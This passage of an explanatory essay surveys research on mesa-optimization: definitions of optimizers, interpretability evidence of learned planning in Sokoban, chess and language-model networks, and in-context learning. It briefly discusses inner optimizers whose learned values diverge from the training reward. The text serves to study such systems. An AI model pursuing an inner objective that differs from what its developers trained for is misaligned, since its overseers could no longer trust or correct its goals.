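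Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver in Filan's example is an optimizer. A person trying to earn money forms an optimizing system together with the surrounding economy, but such a system need not have a separate part that does the optimizing, just as neither a planet nor its star does the orbiting alone.

Critics often object that accounts like this include too much. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions would count any system that settles into a stable state as an optimizer, although people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Flint treats the difference between such systems and more impressive optimizers as one of degree. A barrier stops a ball rolling downhill, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the ball and robot together can cope with more disturbances. The robot is also retargetable,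 because a tiny change to its memory could make it take the ball somewhere else.

Flint's account also seems to leave out some optimization, because it requires a tendency to recover from disturbances. If someone changes a number partway through Newton's method, later steps correct it, but a similar change to the calculus formula produces a wrong answer. The formula therefore doesn't meet the requirement, even though it finds the same best pen as Newton's method.

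The bigger problem for trained models is that the account describes whole systems from the outside. Flint says that a feed-forward network that recognizes faces is not an optimizing system. But *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that an image classifier narrows a huge variety of noisy images, layer by layer, to a single label. Inside the network, this looks like convergence on a small target, yet it doesn't seem to be what people mean by inner optimization.

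The behavioral test suits agents better. A researcher could delete half of a coding agent's work and see whether the agent restores it. If it did, the agent and its files would behave like an optimizing system, but the researcher still wouldn't know whether the agent had compared any plans.

### Direct and amortised optimization

Optimizers can also be divided by when they do the work. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022), by Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a direct optimizer as one that computes the best response afresh in each new situation, while an amortised optimizer has learned from many solved problems how to go straight from a problem to an answer. "Amortised" here means that the large amount of work needed to collect the solutions and learn from them is spread over many later uses, each of which takes little computation.

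For the farmer's pen, the two approaches are:

direct: d\* = argmin over d of (2d + A/d)

amortised: θ\* = argmin over θ of the average of (f_θ(A) − d\*)²

"Argmin" gives the input that produces the smallest value, as "argmax" does for the largest. In the first line, the optimizer finds the best depth *d*\* for one pen of area *A*. In the second, training takes many pens with known best depths and finds the weights θ that make a network *f* reproduce those depths most closely. The network then outputs a depth for any new area in a single forward pass.

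The distinction comes from statistics and is also used in mainstream machine learning. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives "amortized inference" as another name for learning, and contrasts it with search at the time of use, such as generating several answers and keeping the best. Many systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses trained networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a tree search to look ahead.

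Millidge expects direct and amortised optimizers to behave differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before, while an amortised optimizer's performance depends on how well its learned mapping extends beyond its training data. For example, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, but a network that learns which moves to make would have to train on millions of games.

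A direct optimizer is very close to an optimizer in the 2019 sense, since it picks whatever scores best on an objective. In a postscript on mesa-optimization, Millidge asks whether training an amortised optimizer will tend to create a direct one inside it. The new terms therefore add little when deciding whether a model is an inner optimizer. They are more useful for describing systems that don't search, because the 2019 definition puts all of these in one category, from bottle caps to expert game-playing networks, while "amortised" covers only those that reuse the results of earlier optimization.

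However, the boundary is no easier to locate. A program that derives the formula √(*A*/2) again for each pen is optimizing directly, while one that has stored the formula is reusing a solution. Both give the same answers, and a network could store some of the steps and work out the rest.

Millidge thought a transformer's fixed number of layers would make powerful direct optimization difficult within one forward pass. Such optimization could develop across several passes if the model wrote intermediate results into its output or an external memory.

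### Whether gradient descent favors search

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may favor search because a search procedure is a compact way to store good behavior. Ivan Vendrov replied in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) that this kind of compactness has little to do with how gradient descent works. Human programmers often write short programs that search because their time costs more than the computer's.

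Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a calculation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation it uses to score candidates that it then rejects is unavailable for improving its answer in other ways. These limits put search at a disadvantage even without the penalty on slow programs that Hubinger and colleagues considered.

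Vendrov qualified this conclusion. The argument covers only selection, so gradient descent might still produce controllers or systems with goals. Search might also be worth the computation in problems with few patterns to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. And the comparison with human evolution may be misleading, because a genome has to be compact in a way that the weights of current networks do not.

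Much of the debate that followed was about the meaning of "search". Vendrov meant a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best, while Wentworth meant any general method that can find good solutions to a broad class of problems. In Wentworth's view, listing and scoring candidates is a crude way to search, and skilled people spend more of their effort on subproblems and analogies.

Wentworth also gave two reasons why general search might be worth learning: some rules of thumb help with a wide range of problems, and a search procedure can call itself to solve subproblems. As an example of such a rule of thumb, NicholasKees and janus noted that most plans for a long-distance trip include booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the exact destination. A network could use knowledge like this across many tasks, which might justify the training needed to learn a general planner.

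Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method that solves simultaneous equations without trying any solutions. Another commenter argued that a bundle of rules of thumb could not have invented the steam engine without a very long process of trial and error. This commenter was also sure that the network that suggests moves in the game-playing program AlphaZero performs search. Vendrov expected that it did not, and they agreed that they were probably using different definitions.

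Vendrov's argument is a good reason not to expect a network to score thousands of candidates in one forward pass. It is much weaker evidence against general problem-solving, which can work with few explicit candidates. Wentworth considers general problem-solving the ability relevant to the 2019 paper.

### Inner optimization as a matter of degree

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training program for AI safety researchers, suggests that a network may do something between searching and recalling. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster does little or no searching in that second and relies on habits built up over years of play, often through long calculation. The move approximates what a longer search would find.

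According to the post, trained networks probably contain layers of such heuristics, some of which do part of what a search would do. For instance, one layer of a transformer might narrow the options and a later one might evaluate what is left. A neat, separate search module is less likely, partly because the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. A layer also can't pass information back to itself, so if a search needs to evaluate positions at ten successive stages, training has to create that ability ten times, in different layers.

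In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. But *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points to AlphaGo Zero, which still played Go very strongly when its tree search was switched off. The post acknowledges that the network might have been simulating moves internally. Because playing strength can't show whether a network is searching, researchers have begun to examine the insides of networks that play games.

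If the post is right, models become inner optimizers gradually, with GPT-2 doing a little inner optimization, GPT-3 a little more and GPT-4 more again. The post makes some predictions that could prove it wrong if they fail. In the knapsack problem, the task is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. A standard solution, dynamic programming, finds the best choice for small limits and reuses those answers for larger ones. The post predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems will not rediscover this method. It also predicts that a general language model will use different internal mechanisms for chess and Go, even though the same search algorithm could handle both.

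Commenters doubted some of this, arguing that a network may have room for repeated copies of a search step if each layer can do many things at once, especially if the step helps with many tasks. One also expected a network with enough layers to learn dynamic programming. One of the post's authors replied that finding dynamic programming in a network would change their view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

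The limit set by the number of layers applies only to a single forward pass. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* itself says that language models can do fairly complicated reasoning when they think step by step in text, and that a model with a scratchpad or database could make plans and use them later. An agent that works for hours and keeps notes therefore has much more opportunity to search at run time than a model has in one forward pass.

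Treating inner optimization as a matter of degree also requires a way to measure it, which the post does not provide. Counting the candidates considered would rank the five-step search for the best pen below the brute-force search, although both find the same answer. Measuring how much a model improves with extra thinking time might work better, but a model can also use that time to correct errors or learn, without comparing candidates.

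Even a network that compares candidates may not compare the ones a researcher expects. NicholasKees and janus note that chess masters remember real positions better than novices do because they see familiar groups of pieces, and that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. People also simplify problems by searching for constraints, such as threats that any good plan must deal with. If a network does the same, a researcher who looks inside it for a list of possible moves could find none and wrongly conclude that it isn't searching.

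## Whether trained networks search: Sokoban, chess and language models

Researchers have looked for signs of search inside several networks. The most complete account describes a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

### A Sokoban network with no built-in planner

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and open floor, with equal numbers of boxes and target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and wins when every box is on a target. Because the player can't pull boxes, a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. This makes the game a popular test of planning.

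Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so the network had no separate model of the game in which to try out moves. It also had no built-in tree like TreeQN's.

The network's memory consists of many channels, each a grid with one activation for every square of the board. The network updates each square's activations from those of the squares around it, using small grids of weights called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the board. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, then carries its memory over to the next move.

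After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with a built-in tree, solved 57%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and benefit from extra time to think. To test whether extra time helped, they made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. In a later network of the same design, from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a similar benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. With more training, the benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time there.

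As with any gain from extra thinking time, this doesn't show whether the network compares routes.

### Reading plans with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans inside a network of this design. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as where a box will go, from a network's activations. If a simple probe does well with the activations but badly with the raw picture of the board, the network has probably already computed the information.

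For each square, the probe had to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, or whether no box would leave it again. A probe given only the activations at that square did far better than one given only the square's contents. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

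These routes changed as the network ran. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, and the predictions became more accurate over those passes. In some levels, the network replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one that worked.

Probes can also pick up information that a network never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could push a box along a short or a long route and normally chose the short one. They then added two patterns to the network's activations. Along the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associated with "no box will leave this square", and at the box, they added the pattern for the first push of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved 80.6% of the levels by the long route, compared with 4.1% for random patterns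 of a similar size. A similar edit to the agent's own route worked in 98.8% of another 200 levels, compared with 27.8% for random patterns.

### How a route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plans of the network from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* without a probe. In many of its channels, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box on that square in one particular direction. Other channels do the same for the agent's own steps, and some combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call all of these path channels.

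As a simplified example of how a route forms, suppose a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, with a box on square 2 and its target on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the finished plan is high activation on those four squares in a "right" channel.

1. Kernels that read the picture of the board activate square 2, where the box is, and square 5, next to the target.
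2. Other kernels extend the route by one square at a time. Some work forwards from the box and activate square 3, while others work backwards from the target and activate square 4. The two halves now meet.
3. The same kernels would carry the route on past the target and back behind the box, but negative signals at those squares stop them.

The kernels in the second step are the plan extension kernels of the paper's title. They encode part of the game's rules, since each links a square to the square where a box ends up after a push. Some extend a route around a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights, so a route continues straight where it can.

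The network also uses these kernels to abandon dead ends. Walls produce negative activations, and when a route runs into one, the kernels pass the negative activation back along the route. The route weakens square by square until another direction becomes stronger at an earlier junction. In one level, a route growing back from the target took a wrong turn at a junction and hit a wall. That route faded, and a route in the other direction reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

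They repeated this edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a route had suddenly faded next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 48.9% of cases in channels that store nearer moves. The lower figure may be because negative activations have other uses in the channels for nearer moves.

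One of those uses is to choose between routes. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a small difference in activation grows until only one direction is left. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and one disappeared within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels don't suppress each other in this way, so the network can store a plan to push one box down through a square while it is still preparing to push another box right through the same square.

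### Testing the account on the Sokoban network

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do much more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the stored values in a group of channels at each step and recomputed them from the board alone. The channels could still respond to the current position but could not carry a plan from one step to the next.

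| Channels that lost their memory | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |
| Path channels chosen at random | 37 | 41.3% |

The last row controls for the number of channels. Erasing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing 37 other channels. The other channels still matter somewhat, so the division between the two groups isn't perfect.

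Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. Over a sample of 10,000 moves, this worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels. The sample included moves where the agent was pushing a box, during which the agent channels have no influence. The corresponding edits based on probes worked 82.5% and 20.7% of the time. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

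Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on boards much larger than the 10 by 10 ones used in training. The network's last layer fits only the original size, so they replaced it with a small probe that reads off the next move. On a 40 by 40 level, the planned route faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. When they strengthened the kernels that update the memory, the network solved the level. They give the multiplier as 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in an appendix, where they also describe a run in which 1.4 left the route stuck in a loop.

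This is good evidence for their account, because they used it to diagnose the network's failure and then repair it. The failure shows that the network had not learned a method that works on boards of any size.

The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no obvious reason. However, the researchers found the same main structures in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights.

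### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and, unlike the Sokoban network, has no loop.

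The study used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the knight doesn't move to h4.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which involves running a network on two versions of an input, copying some activations from the second run into the first, and seeing how the output changes. The second version of each position had a small alteration, such as a missing piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move. In layer 10, copying the activations at the square of the third move (counting both players' moves) had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%.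 Copying those at the most influential of the squares with no special role would have reduced it only to about 37%.

A probe could also identify the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a copy of the network with random weights. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they noted that they had not tested whether Leela compares different lines, which is closer to what people usually mean by search.

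Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, but could not rule out that all of this was sophisticated pattern matching.

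Even when Leela looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the end. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found.

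The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and Leela's late layers tend to favor safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Anyone who assumed that the look-ahead mechanism determined Leela's moves would have predicted its move incorrectly in every puzzle.

### Planned words in language models

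Language models write one token at a time, but an early word sometimes depends on a later one. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes the noun.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses examples like this to study latent planning, which it defines by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must influence the words leading up to it. Representing "Austin" while reading about the capital of Texas doesn't meet the second condition, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

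Hanna and Ameisen tested open models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. In the version with 14 billion weights, activations that represent "accountant" appeared before the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying these activations by five greatly improved its answers. Models with 1.7 billion weights or fewer always chose "a".

Writing a rhyming couplet may require planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before writing a second line that led up to it. Lindsey and colleagues also found "habit" active before the model began the line, and when they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped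 the line around it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used couplets to separate information that is merely present in a model from information that the model uses. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break could predict the second line's rhyme.

They then patched the activations at the line break with those from a first line that ended differently, such as in "fear" instead of "fright". If the model was using the rhyme stored there, its second line should now rhyme with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of second lines switched to the new rhyme. In every other model, the patch had almost no effect. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in most of these other models, so they apparently used that word directly when producing the rhyme. The information that the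 probes had found at the line break therefore had little or no influence on what the other models wrote.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads. Patching only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of cases. The figures are rough because they come from just five pairs of first lines. Because the test counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, it shows that the model had stored a rhyme sound at the line break, but not that it had already chosen a word.

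### Applying the 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search through candidates for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective.

All these processes meet the **internal** clause, because they run inside the trained network while its weights stay fixed. Leela's network learned to imitate the results of a tree search, so some of its skill is amortised, meaning that it comes from searches run before or during training. But the network still has to work out the third move in a new puzzle, because that move depends on the position.

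**Candidates.** The Sokoban network meets a modest version of this clause. Its memory can hold two routes at once, and one can displace the other. However, these are partial routes on a shared grid, and the network doesn't list complete plans. Cruz's experiment suggests, less directly, that Leela also handles two lines of play. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidates for its rhyme, "rabbit" and "habit", although that alone doesn't show how it chose between them. In the Qwen-3 experiment, the model may simply associate "accountant" with financial records, in which case it needs no search to find the word.

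**Scoring.** In the Sokoban network, activation strength works much like a score, because the stronger route wins. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function, which estimates how good each action is in each situation. But activation strength doesn't measure how good the finished route would be. Shorter routes were usually better in training, because every step slightly reduced the agent's reward. Yet when the researchers started the network off with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes because they are complete sooner, not because it compares their lengths.

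The 2019 definition doesn't specify how a search must score its candidates, so a race of this kind might count. Leela is a harder case because its network's choice of move doesn't always follow the network's own evaluation of the resulting positions. The network has one output for choosing moves and another that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues applied the second output to the puzzles in which Leela had dropped the correct move. In 97% of them, the estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

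The evidence is weakest for the clause that requires an explicit objective. Some channels in the Sokoban network mark the target squares, but nobody has identified a separate part that represents the goal of putting boxes on them. That goal seems to lie in the many kernels that start routes at targets, stop them there and strengthen them.

Researchers could test whether the network is retargetable by moving its internal marker for a target to an empty square and seeing whether the agent delivers a box there. If it did, that would show that the destination is a separate, editable part of the network. A more demanding test would try to make the network keep boxes off the targets by changing only one part of it. The edits described above changed routes or the strength of kernels, so they don't establish whether the network is retargetable.

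Taufeeque and colleagues conclude more confidently that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that their network is one. They say its learned values differ from the training reward by ignoring the penalty for each step, and that this difference is harmless. Their conclusion is reasonable if an inner optimizer only has to build, prune and choose between plans that lead to a goal. The network also easily qualifies as a mesa-controller in Demski's sense, since it steers boxes to targets. It is still unclear whether the network is an inner optimizer if the definition requires an objective stored separately from the process that pursues it.

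### Whether networks rediscover clean search

The post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that networks trained to play chess or to solve mazes or the knapsack problem would not rediscover clean search algorithms. It calls an algorithm "clean" if a programmer could easily write it in Python or if it applies the same simple step repeatedly.

The Sokoban network is close to a counterexample. It repeatedly extends routes by one square from both ends, much like the textbook method called bidirectional search. But the post's argument was about networks that can't run the same layer repeatedly, and the post acknowledged that more recurrence would mean rethinking it. The Sokoban network runs its layers three times per move, so the result counts against the broad prediction more than against the reasoning behind it.

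A network without a loop would be a fairer test. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without a loop, but this doesn't show that the network's method is clean.

Leela has no loop and better fits the post's picture of a messy stack of heuristics. Cruz found that different attention heads matter for different patterns of moves, and that one important head matters more when checkmate is near. The late layers' preference for safe moves also looks like one heuristic overriding another. But the same head helps process the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that Leela has learned something more general than a separate heuristic for each distance.

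The language-model results are mixed on the post's other main claim, that inner optimization grows gradually with model size. Hanna and Ameisen found that medium-sized Qwen-3 models chose "an" correctly more often as they got larger, and that even models that often failed had parts of the mechanism. Ma and Rui instead found a sudden change. When they patched every layer at the line break, the rhyme never switched in the 4- and 12-billion-weight Gemma models, but it switched in 67% of trials with the 27-billion-weight model. The claim is difficult to refute because the post allowed for occasional sharp jumps.

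None of these experiments tests the post's most specific predictions, which are about knapsack problems and whether a general language model uses different mechanisms for chess and Go. The methods that worked on Sokoban could help test the knapsack prediction. A researcher could look in a network's activations for the subproblem solutions that dynamic programming reuses, then change one and see whether the final answer changes as it would in the algorithm.

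## When reacting to observations counts as learning

A model with fixed weights may both search and learn while it is being used. Learning is easier to detect than search because researchers can measure improvement without looking inside the model. But every useful system reacts to what it observes, and researchers disagree about when reacting counts as learning.

### Inner adaptation

Two formulas describe the kind of system in which inner adaptation, or improvement with fixed weights, can occur:

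s_t = U_θ(s_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = π_θ(s_t)

At each step *t*, the system receives an observation *o*, which may include a reward or the correct answer to an earlier question. The update rule *U* combines this observation with the old state to give a new state *s*, and the policy π picks an action *a* based on the new state. The weights θ have no time index because they never change. In the thermometer example from the first section, the state is the forecast, and the update rule averages the old forecast with the latest reading.

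The formulas fit any system with a memory, whether or not it improves. Suppose a network plays the video game Pong and sees one still image at a time. It has to remember the previous image to tell which way the ball is moving, so its actions depend on its history. But its play doesn't get any better after the second image.

Inner adaptation requires performance to improve during the task because of information accumulated in the system's state. A researcher can test for this by erasing the state partway through. The Pong network would recover after one more image, whereas a system that had adapted would drop to its original level of performance and have to improve again.

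### From fixed-weight learning to language models

The idea that a network could learn without changing its weights is older than deep learning. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace part of it to McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper on artificial neural networks, which suggested that loops in a network could replace connections that change. In the early 1990s, Cotter and Conwell advocated "fixed-weight learning", in which the learning process is part of the network's normal operation. Hochreiter and colleagues demonstrated it in 2001 with an LSTM, a recurrent network that controls what enters and leaves its memory.

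Their network had to predict the outputs of mathematical functions. At each step, it received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. When every training sequence comes from a different function, the best-performing weights make the network use early answers to improve later predictions.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They noted that a standard algorithm needed nearly 40 days of play to master an Atari game, while a human needed about two hours. They therefore used a slow algorithm to train a recurrent network that could learn fast.

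The network's inputs include its own past actions and rewards. A trial consists of several episodes in the same environment, and the network's memory lasts for the whole trial, then resets when the environment changes. Training maximizes the reward for the whole trial, so exploring in an early episode can increase that reward if the network uses the results later. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the balance between exploring and exploiting is implicit in this objective, so nobody has to program it.

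Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown chances of paying out. They drew each arm's chance at random between 0 and 1. They compared the network with several human-designed strategies, including the Gittins index, which is optimal when the game never ends and later rewards count for less. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 problems.

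| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did worse than the Gittins strategy in the hardest setting. When the researchers instead trained the same kind of network to imitate that strategy, it matched the strategy's results. This kind of network could therefore encode a better strategy than the slow algorithm had found.

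They also trained a network to find a target in small mazes. In new mazes of the same size, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. Training had allowed only two attempts per maze. When the researchers allowed five, the later routes averaged about 43 steps, so the network kept most of its gain but did not improve further. Occasionally it did not retain the target's location and explored the maze again.

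Wang and colleagues at DeepMind ran similar experiments in 2018, partly to model how the brain's prefrontal cortex learns. In one, which copied an experiment on monkeys, a network chose between images whose chances of reward changed from time to time. It kept improving after the researchers fixed its weights. In another, a two-armed bandit alternated between stable and volatile periods. The network responded more strongly to new results in volatile periods, as people do, and its rate of adjustment came to differ greatly from the learning rate used to train its weights. The researchers concluded that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside the network, and they expected this to happen whenever reinforcement learning trains a system with memory on a series of related tasks.

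The same question arises for in-context learning in language models. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper on GPT-3 originally defined this as the ability to use knowledge from training to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. Irie and Gershman don't find this ability surprising, because a language model predicts a token and then receives the real one, which is the same delayed feedback that Hochreiter and colleagues gave their network. Internet text may also contain enough different tasks for a model to learn how to adapt.

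*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) distinguishes in-context learning from ordinary statistical learning mathematically. Ordinary statistical learning produces a separate predictor *h*(*x*) for each task, while in-context learning uses a single function, *f*(examples, *x*), for every task. Some researchers think *f* performs gradient descent internally, but the definition doesn't require it. Since *f* never changes, one could also say that the model learns nothing and only gives different answers to different inputs.

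### A bandit with two pulls

A small bandit problem shows why behavior alone may not be enough to tell whether a system is learning. A player has two pulls, and each win pays 1. The known arm pays with probability 0.5. The unknown arm pays with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely.

A player who starts with the known arm earns 0.5 on average and gets no information about the other arm. The second pull then also earns 0.5 on average, whichever arm the player chooses, so the expected total is 1.0.

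Starting with the unknown arm also earns 0.5 on average, but the result is informative. If the arm pays, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is the good version:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Another pull of it is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the arm doesn't pay, the probability that it is good drops to 0.1 and another pull is worth only 0.18, so the player should switch to the known arm. Each outcome happens half the time, so the expected total is:

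0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.16

Training on many such games would favor a policy that tries the unknown arm first. One way to implement the policy is a table with two rows:

| Result of first pull | Second pull |
|---|---|
| Paid | Unknown arm |
| Did not pay | Known arm |

Another way is to store the probability that the unknown arm is good, starting at 0.5, and update it by Bayes' rule after each result. The program picks the arm with the higher expected payment and breaks ties in favor of the unknown arm.

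The table and the program make the same choices in every possible game, so no test on these games could tell them apart. Both earn 0.5 on average from the first pull and 0.66 from the second, so both improve with experience. Many people would still say that the program learns about the arm while the table only reacts.

Longer games make a table less practical. Before the last of ten pulls, the unknown arm may have produced any of 512 sequences of wins and losses, and a simple table would need a row for each. The program needs only wins minus losses, because each win multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 9 and each loss divides them by 9.

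The best strategy also changes. After one failure, the unknown arm is worth another try if at least 13 pulls remain, because there is still a 10% chance that it is much better than the other arm. A program that always chose the arm with the higher immediate payment would not try it again.

Changing the game can also distinguish the two systems. Suppose the known arm pays with probability 0.85, and both systems receive that number as an input. A program that uses the number in its comparison would play the known arm twice and earn 1.70 on average. The table cannot use the number, so it would still start with the unknown arm and earn about 1.34.

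### The 2020 dispute

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued online about whether the networks of Wang and colleagues were inner optimizers. Rohin Shah, one of these researchers, thought the results should hardly change anyone's opinion. Shah's argument had two premises:

1. The best policy for a bandit problem has to keep track of past rewards and use them to choose.
2. Reinforcement learning tends to find a policy close to the best one for the problem it trains on.

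One could have predicted from the premises that a network trained on bandits would probably keep track of past rewards. Shah compared this to a Pong network looking at the ball before moving the paddle. A bandit player has to look at past rewards for the same reason.

Shah accepted that the network learned through its activations, but objected to treating this as evidence of internal search, since a good policy might instead rely on memorized responses.

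Shah acknowledged that the second premise has exceptions, and the RL² network's result with 50 arms is an example. Shah's critic also pointed out that Wang and colleagues were surprised by their own results, although most of them had published on machine learning. Shah accepted this as evidence that the results were less obvious than they seemed.

The critic added that Wang and colleagues had tested whether their network used a model of its task to look ahead, and had found signs that it did. But they inferred this from the network's behavior, so the difficulty with the two-pull bandit applies here too.

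Evan Hubinger, who helped write the 2019 definition, agreed that one can't infer anything about internal structure from the results. He gave a different reason to expect them. The outer algorithm can respond to an action only after the model has taken it, so if choosing a good action requires working something out first, the model has to do that work itself. Shah thought this was the same point in other words.

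Another participant doubted that timing was the explanation. A reinforcement learning algorithm can update the weights after every step, but a recurrent network trained this way on bandits would probably still learn to adapt. The participant suggested that weight updates are a poor way to keep track of what happens within one game, because gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, while activations can change by any amount. In the two-pull bandit, for instance, a single failure should cut the belief that the arm is good from 0.5 to 0.1.

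The same participant argued that nothing within a single step should count as learning, because learning suggests a lasting change. Hubinger replied that predicting a person's next words requires a model to learn from the prompt what that person is trying to do. The participant accepted this as learning in the everyday sense, but not as evidence of an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

By this point, "learning" could mean an update to the weights, a lasting change of state or an inference from a prompt. The participant had already proposed either dropping the word or reserving it for weight updates, and describing more concretely how a policy responds to what it observes. This would reduce the confusion but would not settle how widely a model can adapt.

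Abram Demski thought this was the important question. Demski had at first treated the results of Wang and colleagues as significant evidence of inner optimization, but came to see them as weak evidence after Shah's objection. Demski then described a spectrum that runs from learning a particular task to learning how to learn, and illustrated it with a network that predicts the weather:

- If rain always lasts exactly two days, the network learns to predict a second rainy day after the first. This is ordinary prediction.
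- If long rainy spells are more likely to continue, its predictions during a rainy spell improve with each wet day. This begins to look like learning from examples.
- If the pattern itself keeps changing, the network has to work out the current one from recent days. Sun and rain might alternate for a while, then give way to a cycle of two wet days and one dry. A network that handles many such changes starts to resemble a general learning algorithm.

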